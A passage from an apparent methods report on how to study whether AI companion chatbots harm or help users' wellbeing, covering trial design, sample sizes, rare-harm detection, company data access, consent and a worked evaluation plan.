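*Intervals calculated from the published 95% intervals. The limit of 0.10 is for illustration, since nobody registered it for these trials.*

The bottom row and the top two rows would all appear as "no significant effect" in an abstract. Only the top two are evidence that any effect is small, and neither compares using a chatbot with not using one.

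Equivalence tests need large samples. If the true effect is zero, a trial needs about 1,700 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out effects larger than 0.10 SD in either direction, and about 5,700 per group for the regulator's limit of 0.055 SD. Adjusting for starting scores roughly halves these numbers if starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7.

### When an average of zero hides harm

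An equivalence test on the average can't show that a companion is safe for everyone. Suppose it harms 10% of users by 0.5 SD and helps the other 90% by about 0.06 SD. The average effect is

0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 0.056 ≈ 0

Among a million users, 100,000 would be substantially worse off, and even a perfect estimate of the average would be zero.

Other summaries would hardly reveal the problem either. The share of people scoring above a cut-off would rise only from 10% to 10.3%, because the small benefits keep some people below it. Scores would be more spread out in the companion group, since some people got worse and others got better. But if the effects are unrelated to starting scores, the standard deviation would grow by only about 1.4%, and detecting that would take roughly 42,000 people per group.

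Researchers have a better chance of detecting harm if they can predict who is at risk. Suppose all the harmed users are among the 20% who already had few friends. Half of that subgroup is then harmed and half helped, so the average effect within it is about −0.22 SD, while users outside it gain 0.06 SD. A trial that registered this subgroup in advance could detect the difference.

A paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* gives a reason to register a test of whether companions affect isolated and well-connected users differently. *The Loneliness Divide* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the paper, by Zhang Qiyang and two colleagues, proposes that people with strong social ties use companions to supplement their relationships, while isolated people use them as a substitute and lose social skills. This is a framework built on existing research, not a new trial. In 2002, Robert Kraut's team found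 a similar pattern for internet use, which predicted better outcomes for people with more social support and worse outcomes for people with less. The result should not be assumed, though, because intense users with small networks in the Character.AI survey reported higher wellbeing than equally isolated light users.

To claim that an effect differs between subgroups, researchers need to test that difference, not just whether the effect is significant in each subgroup. With two subgroups of equal size, detecting the difference takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same magnitude.

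### Estimating an effect for each person

Patti Valkenburg and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam have tried to estimate the effect of social media on each adolescent separately. They ask the same adolescents about their use and mood dozens of times, then check how the two vary together within each person.

*The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020) had participants answer questions six times a day for a week. After scrolling without posting, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. In a much longer diary study by van der Wal and colleagues, 479 adolescents completed 44,211 evening questionnaires over about 100 days. By the team's count, social media had a negative effect on happiness for 64.3%, a positive effect for 11.3%, and little or none for the rest. For 13.6% of adolescents,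 it lowered at least one of happiness, self-esteem and closeness to friends, and raised another.

The effects were mostly small, averaging −0.08. From the published spreads, I estimate that happiness was roughly one point lower out of 100 on days with about an hour and a half more use than usual, so it would be misleading to call this a crisis for each adolescent. The researchers measured use and happiness on the same evening, so a bad day may also have led to more scrolling.

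The percentages are also less reliable than they look. With about 92 questionnaires per person, the estimated effect for one adolescent has a standard error of around 0.10, twice the 0.05 limit that separated "negative" from "none". If every adolescent had the same true effect of −0.08, separate estimates with that much noise would put about 62% in the negative group, 29% in the middle and 10% in the positive group, which is close to the published split. Some of the variation the study found is probably real, because its statistical model pulls noisy estimates towards the average, but the percentages alone can't show how much. Vuorre et al. (2025) criticise this line of research for drawing conclusions about individuals that the estimates can't support.

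Social media's effects on a person don't seem to be fixed either. *Changing or stable?* (Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues, 2024) followed 297 adolescents through two three-week periods six months apart. The effects estimated for each person in the two periods had a correlation of only 0.05 to 0.25. A Covid lockdown between the periods may have lowered the correlation, and noise would also lower it. Whatever the cause, a label of "harmed by social media" based on three weeks of a teenager's data would often be wrong six months later.

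Most companion trials can't identify who is harmed, because each participant is in only one group and some people get worse in any group. In the British advice trial, about 6–8% got worse in each condition.

A trial could instead switch each person between weeks with the companion and weeks without it, in random order. If someone's loneliness normally varies by 0.5 SD from week to week, detecting an effect of 0.5 SD on that one person would take about 16 weeks with the companion and 16 without. This design works only for effects that appear and fade quickly, so it can't measure the gradual loss of friends.

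### Number needed to harm

The *number needed to harm* expresses a risk in people instead of standard deviations:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with the companion − risk without it)

If depression rises from 10% to 11.9%, the number needed to harm is 1 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 53, so one extra person is depressed for every 53 who use the companion. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the number needed to harm was 23 for wanting the AI more while liking it less, but that trial compared warm models with cold ones. A number needed to harm is hard to interpret without its comparison condition and time period.

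The number needed to harm also counts only the net change. If a companion pushes five people in every 100 above the cut-off and brings three below it, the risk rises by two percentage points and the number needed to harm is 50, even though the companion harmed one person in 20. In the example where 10% of users get worse by 0.5 SD, the number would be about 300. Researchers should also publish the risks with and without the companion, and a confidence interval for the difference between them. When that interval includes zero, the data are consistent with both a number needed to harm and a number needed to benefit.

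### Harms too rare for a trial

Suicide, psychosis and severe dependence need their own analysis. A few cases won't move an average wellbeing score, and most people wouldn't accept a death in exchange for a slight improvement in everyone else's mood. The obstacle is the number of people required:

| Risk without the companion | People per group to detect a doubling | Expected cases among 1,000 non-users |
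|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 2,300 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 23,500 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 235,000 | 0.1 |

*For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level.*

None of the companion trials so far comes near the bottom row. Finding no cases is only slightly reassuring, because if none of *n* people has a problem, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. If a trial finds no suicides among 1,000 users, for example, the risk could still be about 30 in 10,000. Trials also tend to exclude people in crisis, who may be most at risk.

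A *case-control study* needs far fewer people because it starts with those who already have the problem. Suppose researchers find 200 people with a first episode of psychosis and 400 similar people without one, and check who used a companion in the previous three months:

| | Used a companion | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 60 | 140 |
| No psychosis | 80 | 320 |

The *odds ratio* is (60 × 320) ÷ (140 × 80) ≈ 1.7, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 2.5. When an outcome is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, so companion users would have about 1.7 times non-users' risk of psychosis.

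The result would still be an association. Early psychosis can make people withdraw and talk to a chatbot for hours, so researchers should measure use before the first symptoms appeared. Families looking for an explanation may also remember chatbot use that other families forget. Usage logs would help with both problems.

Incident reports from users, doctors and journalists can reveal a harm that nobody thought to measure. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, describes a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* that drew on existing research to link emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms, harmful advice and self-harm. Researchers can use a list like this to decide what to look for, but not to estimate the risk, because nobody knows how many similar users had no such problem, and news coverage prompts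 more people to report harm.

Reports of benefit have the same limits. SmarterArticles describes a 2024 survey in which 30 of 1,006 student Replika users said, without being asked, that the chatbot had stopped their suicidal thoughts. It may have saved some of their lives. But suicidal thoughts can also pass without one, and the survey couldn't include anyone who had died.

Linking companion accounts to health records could provide both the cases and the number of users. With consent and strong privacy protection, researchers could compare hospital admissions among hundreds of thousands of users and similar non-users. They could also compare each user's months of heavy use with their other months. Health records miss anyone who never sought care, and the companies hold the usage data.

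Where individual records aren't available, researchers can use regional ones. The World Happiness Report describes studies of the spread of high-speed internet that used hospital records and suicide statistics. Most found that mental health got worse, but one US study found fewer suicides, which the researchers attributed mainly to better local economies. Regional data makes it hard to isolate the effect of social media, because broadband also brought jobs.

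### What OpenAI's prevalence figures show

The largest published counts of people in distress come from a company. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October of that year, estimates how often ChatGPT conversations contain signs of three problems:

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
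| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

*The message figure for suicide also covers suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. Some people appear in more than one row.*

For every 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people. Having that many users in distress is a strong reason to care how the model replies to them, whatever the cause.

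The figures don't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk of any of these problems, because we don't know how common they would be among the same people without it. Non-users have no ChatGPT conversations to scan, and a survey of suicidal thoughts in the general population would count something different. People may also turn to ChatGPT because they are already in crisis.

The counts could be too high or too low. OpenAI warns that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that the estimates "may change materially". If 0.04% of users truly show signs of psychosis or mania, a system that catches three quarters of them and wrongly flags 0.04% of everyone else will report 0.07%, and most of the people it flags will not have shown those signs. If the true figure is 0.10%, a system that catches 70% of cases with no false positives will also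 report 0.07%. In a later post about context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in ordinary ones, which makes them easy to miss.

A weekly figure can't be converted into a yearly one either. If 0.15% of users show suicidal intent each week, the yearly figure could range from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people every week.

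OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesired replies by 65–80% in these areas. That figure measures what the model writes, not what happens to users afterwards. Some of the supporting tests used deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that the error rates in those tests don't represent ordinary use. The clinicians who judged replies agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

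The same detection system could produce much better evidence if OpenAI randomly assigned users to two versions of a model and counted the flagged users in each group. Detection errors would matter less, provided they were equally common with both versions. Detecting a 10% rise in flagged users, from 0.15% to 0.165%, would take about 1.1 million people per group, which is feasible only for a company of this size. The experiment would show which version is safer, but not whether either is safer than no chatbot. OpenAI says future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, so a change between years could reflect a new definition.

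### What lawsuits contribute

Lawsuits can uncover evidence that researchers can't otherwise get. Meta's 2020 experiment on giving up Facebook became public because US school districts sued the company and obtained its internal documents. In a case about a companion, the full chat history can provide stronger evidence about one person than any survey could. It can show whether a user's suicidal thoughts began before the conversations did, whether the company's systems detected them, and how the model replied.

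A court verdict is limited evidence about users in general. People sue because something terrible happened, so court cases can't show how often it happens. Juries also decide questions that aren't scientific, such as whether a company gave adequate warnings. WellBeing International notes that a jury recently found Meta and Google liable for harming young users' mental health. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* reports that thousands of similar cases are on the way, and that the companies argued in their defence that no scientific evidence showed their platforms caused harm. The jury's decision doesn't settle that scientific dispute for other users.

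Population studies can inform these cases in turn. Civil courts often ask whether a product more likely than not caused an injury. If a companion multiplies the risk of some outcome by *R*, and the estimate is free of confounding, the share of cases among users that would not have happened without it is roughly

(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*

A doubling of risk gives a 50% chance that the companion caused a given user's case, and the odds ratio of 1.7 in the psychosis example gives about 42%. At 42%, a court that knew nothing else about the person would conclude that the companion probably wasn't the cause, even though it caused about two in every five cases among users. The person's chat history might raise or lower that probability.

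## Getting data from companies and keeping the research independent

Some of the most useful records exist only at the companies that run AI companions. A court can order a company to hand over one user's chat history, but researchers who want to study thousands of users usually have to ask, and the company can refuse or set conditions.

### What only companies hold

| Record | Question it could help answer |
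|---|---|
| Exact use on every device | Does someone's wellbeing change after they use the companion more than usual? |
| Dates of each model version | Did users' wellbeing change when the model did? |
| Safety interventions, such as crisis messages | Do they help the people who receive them? |
| Internal experiments | Which design features affect wellbeing? |
| Records of users who left | How do people who quit differ from those who stay? |

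None of these records measures wellbeing. A log can show that Nadia talked to her companion for 40 minutes at 2 a.m., but not how lonely she was the next day. To answer the questions in the table, researchers have to link the logs to surveys or health records.

With a company's records of safety interventions, researchers could test whether those interventions help. Suppose the company's software gives each conversation a risk score from 0 to 100 and shows a crisis helpline at 80 or above. Users who scored 81 were probably in about as much distress as users who scored 79, so if those just above the cut-off are doing better a week later than those just below it, the helpline is the likely reason. This method is called *regression discontinuity*, and it requires the company's scores, which outsiders don't have. Comparing everyone who saw the helpline with everyone who didn't would make it look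 harmful, because people see it only when they seem to be in distress.

Internal experiments could be even more useful. Companies often run *A/B tests*, in which they randomly give users different versions of a product. Suppose a company gives two versions of a companion to a million people each, and 1% of them answer a wellbeing survey. With 10,000 answers per group, the 95% confidence interval would extend only about 0.03 SD either side of the estimated difference. The low response rate would bias the results less than in an ordinary survey, because similar people should answer in both groups. But one version might make attached users more likely to reply, so researchers should compare response rates between the groups.

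Such tests also raise an ethical problem, because few people would expect a company to test secretly whether a chatbot makes them lonelier. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* argues that companies should tell users about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and let them opt in. That would make the tests smaller and less representative.

### Five routes to the data

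| Route | Coverage | Main bias | Privacy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company collaboration | All use of one company's products, including by people who left | The company may choose the questions and the data | Researchers may never need names or chat text | Weak, unless a contract protects it |
| Data donation | Volunteers' own histories, from any product that lets them download one | Who volunteers, and what they leave out | Users choose what to share, but chats also describe other people | Strong |
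| Device tracking | Time in every app on one device, usually without the chats | Who agrees, and use on other devices | Intrusive, since it covers unrelated apps | Strong |
| Legal access | Only the companies and data that a law covers | What the company recorded | A regulator sets the conditions | Strong, though the company still extracts the data |
| Litigation | Internal documents and individual chat histories | Lawyers select what supports their case | Courts may seal sensitive records | Independent of the company, but not of the dispute |

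Researchers can check data from one source against data from another. For example, they could ask 200 people in a company's dataset to donate their own histories. If the donated files show 45 sessions a month and the company's files show 30, either one set is incomplete or the two are based on different definitions of a session.

### The precedent of video games

Researchers who study video games have already persuaded companies to share logs. For *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (2021), Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski worked with Electronic Arts and Nintendo of America. The companies emailed players of two games a survey invitation, and the survey asked about their feelings over the past two weeks. The companies identified each player by a *hashed ID*, a scrambled code that stays the same for each account. The researchers used these IDs to match survey answers to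 play sessions without learning who the players were.

In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (2022), Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues extended the method to seven publishers and surveyed players three times, two weeks apart.

| Players | Invited | Answered | Difference in wellbeing with more play (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville*, 2020 | 250,000 | 518 (0.21%) | +0.10 SD per 10 hours over two weeks (0.02 to 0.18) |
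| *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*, 2020 | 342,825 | 6,011 (1.75%) | +0.06 SD per 10 hours over two weeks (0.03 to 0.09) |
| Seven games, 2021 | 5.2 million | About 38,600 (0.7%) | +0.03 points on a 13-point scale per extra hour a day (−0.09 to 0.16) |

*The companies could supply matching logs for 471 of the 518 players in the first row and 2,756 of the 6,011 in the second. The last row counts only people who played during the study.*

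The 2020 results are associations, and Johannes and colleagues point out that people who feel good may play more. The seven-game study used a within-person model and found little or no effect of play on wellbeing or of wellbeing on play, though changes in people's free time could have hidden an effect.

The larger problem is missing survey answers. Even in the seven-game study, more than 99% of the people invited are missing from the analysis, and only 29% of those in the first survey took the third. Vuorre and colleagues tested how much the missing answers could affect the results. More play appeared to improve wellbeing when they assumed that people who dropped out felt worse than the model predicted, and to reduce it when they assumed that those people felt better. Exact logs don't solve this, because the missing information is about wellbeing.

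Companies can reduce the problem because they also have usage logs for people who ignored the email. Researchers could ask for an anonymous summary of those people's use and give more weight to answers from the kinds of users who rarely replied. This would correct for differences in use, but not for unhappy users being less willing to answer than happy users with the same habits.

A study of one product can also miss what people do elsewhere. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) used records covering 150 Nintendo Switch games for 703 US adults. Time spent playing did not predict wellbeing, though equivalence tests were inconclusive. Logs from one companion company would likewise miss any use of other companies' chatbots.

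### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's platform study with MIT, published in 2025 alongside their four-week trial, is the nearest equivalent for chatbots. It examined conversations without anyone reading them:

1. Each day, OpenAI found the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode and added them to a group of heavy users. It also drew a random sample of voice users for comparison.
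2. A language model checked each conversation for five broad themes, such as loneliness and dependence. If it found one, it checked for related details from a list of 20, such as whether the user sought emotional support or ChatGPT used a pet name.
3. The system stored the resulting labels under each person's internal user ID, without keeping the text for the study.
4. A pop-up offered both groups an 11-question survey. For the heavy users, OpenAI joined the answers to the labels through the same ID.

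Most heavy users rarely or never triggered a given label, but a small number triggered some labels in more than half of their conversations. People who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to have more emotional conversations with it.

The study doesn't show whether those people were better or worse off. The survey asked mostly about attitudes to ChatGPT, such as whether losing access would be upsetting, and included no standard measure of loneliness or depression. Although 4,076 people answered it, the joined analysis covered only about 400, because it was limited to heavy users who wrote or spoke mostly in English. The paper doesn't report how many people saw the pop-up, so readers can't calculate a response rate.

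The results on change over time need similarly careful interpretation. People entered the heavy-user group on a day of unusually heavy use, so their use would tend to fall afterwards even if nothing else changed. The analysis also required at least 14 days of use, which excluded people who quit quickly.

OpenAI published the instructions for its classifiers, so other researchers can try them on their own data. But they can't check how often the labels were wrong in this study, because they don't have the conversations. OpenAI had tested each classifier only on a small set of internal examples. A better check would be to recruit a few hundred users who agree to let independent raters read their conversations, then compare the raters' labels with the classifiers'. This would preserve everyone else's privacy.

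Outsiders also can't see which other analyses OpenAI tried. Its staff analysed the platform data, while the MIT researchers advised on the survey questions. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint announcement by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, describes an analysis of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", but the paper reports about 36 million classifications of just over 3 million conversations. A reader who took "interactions" to mean conversations would overestimate the sample more than tenfold.

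### Legal access in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to company data. It covers online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT now counts as a very large search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, so as of December 2026 researchers cannot yet use Article 40 to get ChatGPT data.

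It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that it applies to the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. But a conversation about a break-up may never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but regulators haven't settled the question. Article 40 doesn't apply to smaller companion apps, even if their users are deeply attached to them.

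The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two kinds of access. Researchers can ask a company directly for data that is already public on its service. This is little help with companions, because most conversations are private. To get non-public data, researchers must:

- belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests
- disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data
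- study a risk that the act covers, which can include serious harm to mental wellbeing
- publish their results free of charge

Researchers apply through a national regulator, which requests the data from the company on their behalf if it approves the application (Coimisiún na Meán, *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, would handle requests for ChatGPT data because OpenAI's European company is in Ireland. The regulator normally has 80 working days, about 16 weeks, to decide.

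The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). Under these rules, researchers can request data such as individual users' engagement histories, the results of A/B tests and records of changes to moderation systems. A company can't automatically refuse to share commercially sensitive data, but the regulator may require researchers to work with it inside a secure computer system.

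These rights may be slow to produce data. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data. Researchers would also need users' cooperation to measure wellbeing, because Article 40 gives access only to data a company has already recorded.

### The US and the UK

US regulators can demand information from AI companion companies, but researchers don't get access to what the companies hand over. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test for and limit harm to young users. The commission can issue these orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It can publish general findings, but it has to protect trade secrets.

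California's Senate Bill 243, enacted in October 2025, will make some company data public. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services and how they respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports can't include personal information, and the office must publish the data.

Those referral counts will be hard to interpret. If one company reports 10,000 referrals and another reports 2,000, the first may have more users in distress, more users overall, or software that shows the referral message more readily. To compare the two, researchers would need at least the number of users and the rule that triggers a referral.

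In the UK, the regulator Ofcom can demand information from services covered by the Online Safety Act. Ofcom said in 2024 that these include services where users can share their own chatbots with others, as on Character.AI. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations giving online safety researchers a right of access to data, but the act doesn't grant that right itself.

### What the Character.AI dispute shows about consent

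Data that could help researchers can also expose the people it describes. Character.AI keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction this archive. Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026) reports that the archive included the chats of 2.1 million minors, and that only one bidder was disclosed before the auction, an entity set up one day before it was picked.

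Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C. opposed the plan, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026). They argued that the company had promised users never to sell their data. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction, subject to court approval. It said that user data would move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

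People who told a chatbot about their fears in 2024 could hardly have agreed to share them with a buyer that didn't exist yet. Consent to use a product is therefore a poor basis for research, and a company's promise may not survive a change of owner. A research consent form should state:

- whether researchers will receive times of use, labels or the conversations themselves
- whether they will join this data to surveys or health records
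- who will hold the data, where, and for how long
- what will happen to it if the company is sold or goes bankrupt
- how participants can withdraw, and when it becomes too late to remove their data

A user's consent doesn't cover the other people they talk about. For example, a user may have told her companion about her former partner's drinking, but he never agreed to have that used in research. Researchers should remove such details or, where possible, collect only labels describing the conversations instead of the text. For minors, they would normally need a parent's permission as well as the young person's agreement, and should ask participants to consent again when they turn 18. A university should hold the research copy of the data so that the company can't sell it if it goes bankrupt.

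### The case for and against company involvement

Some studies are practical only with a company's help. A trial that could rule out effects above 0.10 SD needs about 3,400 people in total. At the response rate among *Animal Crossing* players, researchers would have to invite about 194,000 users to recruit enough. Companies can reach that many people, randomly assign design changes, and fix a harmful feature as soon as the results are clear.

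Company staff also understand the records. In the *Animal Crossing* data, some sessions had wrong start and end times but correct durations, which Nintendo's team had checked. An outsider who calculated playing time from the start and end times would have introduced errors without knowing it.

A company with money at stake can influence the evidence without falsifying anything. It can choose questions that are unlikely to reveal harm, share data only from its safest product, or end a project when early results look bad. Researchers who hope for more data later may also hesitate to criticise the company.

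A company's veto over publication is especially damaging because the published research can mislead readers even if every paper is honest and correctly analysed. Suppose a companion lowers wellbeing by 0.05 SD, and many teams each run a trial with 800 people per group. About 17% of the trials will find statistically significant harm. If the company blocks those and allows the rest, the average published estimate will shrink from −0.05 to about −0.035 SD, and no published trial will report significant harm.

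Researchers should accept companies' data only on terms that limit the companies' influence over the research. Refusing to work with companies at all would leave researchers with only volunteers' data and whatever regulators can obtain.

### Terms for a credible collaboration

| Term | What the agreement should say | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Researchers publish their outcomes and analysis plan before they receive the data | Either side choosing the most convenient result |
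| No veto | The company has a short, fixed period to point out factual errors and privacy risks, but can't block publication | Unwelcome findings disappearing |
| Independent analysis | Outside researchers choose the questions and work from individual records, not company summaries | The company filtering the evidence |
| Secure copy | A university or public archive keeps the data and code, and other researchers can apply to rerun the analysis | Errors that nobody can find |
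| Disclosed funding | The paper lists payments, free data, staff time and other ties between the researchers and the company | Hidden conflicts of interest |

The video game studies met several of these terms. Johannes and colleagues told participants that they would analyse and report the results independently of Electronic Arts, and they published their data and code. They did not preregister the study, but they advised later teams to preregister theirs. Vuorre and colleagues also shared their data and code without preregistering. Companion researchers usually can't publish their data this openly, because a conversation reveals far more about a person than a record of playing time does. A secure copy lets other researchers check the work without anyone's chats being made public.

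Even with all five terms, the company still extracts the data. Researchers can check for missing records by creating test accounts, using them at known times, and confirming that every session appears in the files. They should keep the test accounts secret from the staff who prepare the data.

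## A worked evaluation plan, and how to judge a published study

Suppose the maker of a companion app accepts those terms and gives a university access to its logs. The university's researchers want to know whether the app makes adults more or less lonely. The answer may differ between someone thinking of installing the app and someone like Nadia, who has used one for a year, so the researchers plan three studies.

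| | Randomised offer | Randomised pause | Year-long cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What does getting the app do to adults who want a companion but don't have one? | What does stopping do to established users? | Does loneliness change after people use the app more than they usually do? |
| Comparison | Similar adults who get no offer | Established users who pause for one day | Each person's own usual level |
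| Primary outcome | Loneliness (UCLA-8) at week 12 | Loneliness at week 12 | Loneliness every three months |
| Dose measure | App logs, plus phone records of other chatbots | App logs, a blocker for other chatbots, and self-reports | Logged minutes of companionship conversation |
| Length | 12 weeks | 12 weeks, with extra surveys after 3 days and 2 weeks | 12 months, with five surveys |
| Main analysis | Intention-to-treat difference, adjusted for starting loneliness | The same | Within-person lagged model |

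In all three, the loneliness questionnaire tells people not to count AI as company.

The offer study is a *trial within a cohort*. People join a long-running survey and agree that researchers may offer some of them new products. The researchers offer the app to a random selection of them, and everyone else just keeps answering surveys. Nobody is waiting for the app, which avoids the main problem with waiting lists.

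In the pause study, both groups receive the same total payment, so money doesn't explain a difference between them. Anyone can go back to the app without leaving the study.

The cohort covers a longer period but can't rule out hidden confounders. The researchers can check the cohort's method by applying it to people in the offer study, ignoring the random assignment. If the result differs from the randomised comparison, as happened in the 2020 Facebook trial, they should put little weight on the cohort's year-long estimate.

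### How many people

The researchers decide that 0.10 SD is the smallest effect of interest. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the standard formula for comparing two equal groups. With effects in standard deviations, it becomes

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect²

The 1.96 sets the threshold for significance at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The 2 is there because chance affects the averages of both groups. Three adjustments follow:

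| Step | Calculation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Detect 0.10 SD | 2 × 2.8² ÷ 0.10² | About 1,570 |
| Adjust for starting loneliness | 1,570 × (1 − 0.7²) | About 800 |
| Allow for 20% dropout | 800 ÷ 0.8 | About 1,000 |
| Allow for the offer changing use in only half | 1,000 ÷ 0.5² | About 4,000 |

The second row uses an assumed correlation of 0.7 between starting and final loneliness. Starting scores then account for 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in final scores, and adjusting for them removes that part.

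A correlation of 0.7 may be optimistic. Walters, Jacques and colleagues calculated 464 such correlations from 20 health trials and found an average of 0.50 (*Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, 2019). The averages were 0.66 and 0.67 in two trials with older people living independently, who may resemble companion users more than hospital patients do. At 0.50, the final figure rises from 4,000 to about 5,900 per group, so a small pilot is worth running first.

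The last row has the largest effect on the sample size. Suppose 60% of people who get the offer use the app, and 10% of people who don't get the offer use it anyway. The offer has changed use in only half the group, so a 0.10 SD effect of using the app becomes a 0.05 SD difference between the groups. Halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed. The World Bank's *Power Calculations 101* shows that if an offer changes behaviour in a quarter of people, the study must be 16 times as large as with full take-up, and if it changes behaviour in a tenth, 100 times as large.

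The same article suggests recruiting people who have already applied for a programme, which is why the offer study includes only adults who want a companion. The World Bank's follow-up, *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, adds that the loss is smaller when the people with the most to gain are the most likely to take part. That may not be true of companions, so the researchers keep the cautious figure.

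Take-up is hard to predict. According to *The Trial within Cohorts (TwiCs) study design in oncology*, three cancer trials of this kind had to revise their sample sizes because the share of people refusing the offer differed from the forecast. The researchers therefore plan to check take-up after the first 500 offers, without looking at the loneliness results. If the offer has changed use in 40% of people instead of 50%, they will need about 6,250 people per group.

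The pause study can be smaller. If 80% of the pause group stay off the app and everyone in the other group keeps using it, the study needs 1,000 ÷ 0.8², or about 1,560 people per group. No simple formula gives the sample size for the cohort, so the researchers simulate data with a known effect and different amounts of dropout, then check how often the analysis finds the effect.

When a trial is planned around too large an effect, its significant results can exaggerate the true one. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, then found a reduction in loneliness of 0.10 SD. At that trial's precision, only estimates of about 0.09 SD or more could be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.05 SD, every significant result from such a trial will exaggerate it.

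### Registration, dropout and model updates

The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 things that the plan for any randomised trial should contain, including the reason for choosing the comparison, the assumptions behind the sample size and how the researchers will define harm. An outcome needs a full definition as well as a name. For the offer study, the registered definition might be "average UCLA-8 score 12 weeks after assignment, adjusted for the starting score, among everyone assigned".

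Plans sometimes have to change, and it is useful to report the changes. The AI deactivation researchers had registered a plan to compare scores at the start and end, but their main analysis also used all the surveys in between. They reported the change and showed that an analysis closer to the original plan gave similar results.

Recruiting extra people to allow for dropout restores the study's precision but doesn't remove bias. Suppose 20% of the offer group drop out, and they are 0.2 SD lonelier than the people who stay. The group's average will look 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 SD better than it is, which is nearly as large as the 0.05 SD difference the study is designed to detect. The researchers therefore pay people for answering surveys, whether or not they use the app, and follow up non-responders with a one-minute version of the loneliness scale. They also register how they will test the result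 against pessimistic assumptions about anyone still missing.

The app itself may change during the study. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* adds 15 items to an earlier version of the SPIRIT list, and *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* asks researchers to state which version of a system they tested and whether it changed. For a companion, the log should record:

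- the date of each update and which users received it
- the model version
- changes to the companion's instructions, memory or safety filters
- what the company told users

The company agrees not to change the app version used in the offer study, except for urgent safety fixes. If it has to release a fix, the researchers can estimate the app's effect separately for people who joined before and after it, because each week's recruits include people with and without an offer.

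### Watching for harm

Many trials of mental health apps barely assess harm. Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026), in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, reviewed 37 studies with young people. Only 12 described how they assessed adverse events, and 8 reported them as an outcome. A button for reporting problems isn't enough to detect harm. Kirk and colleagues put one in every conversation, but participants used it only to report technical faults.

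Asking users directly finds far more people in difficulty. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports a test of a safety system for Sona, a wellbeing chatbot. Everyone answered a standard question about thoughts of death or self-harm over the previous two weeks. Any answer above "not at all" alerted a clinician, who phoned the person to assess the risk and make a safety plan. In a second phase, a language model also read each conversation after it ended and sent an alert if it found signs of danger.

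| | First phase | Second phase (people with at least mild symptoms) |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| Positive at the start | 13% | 20.5% |
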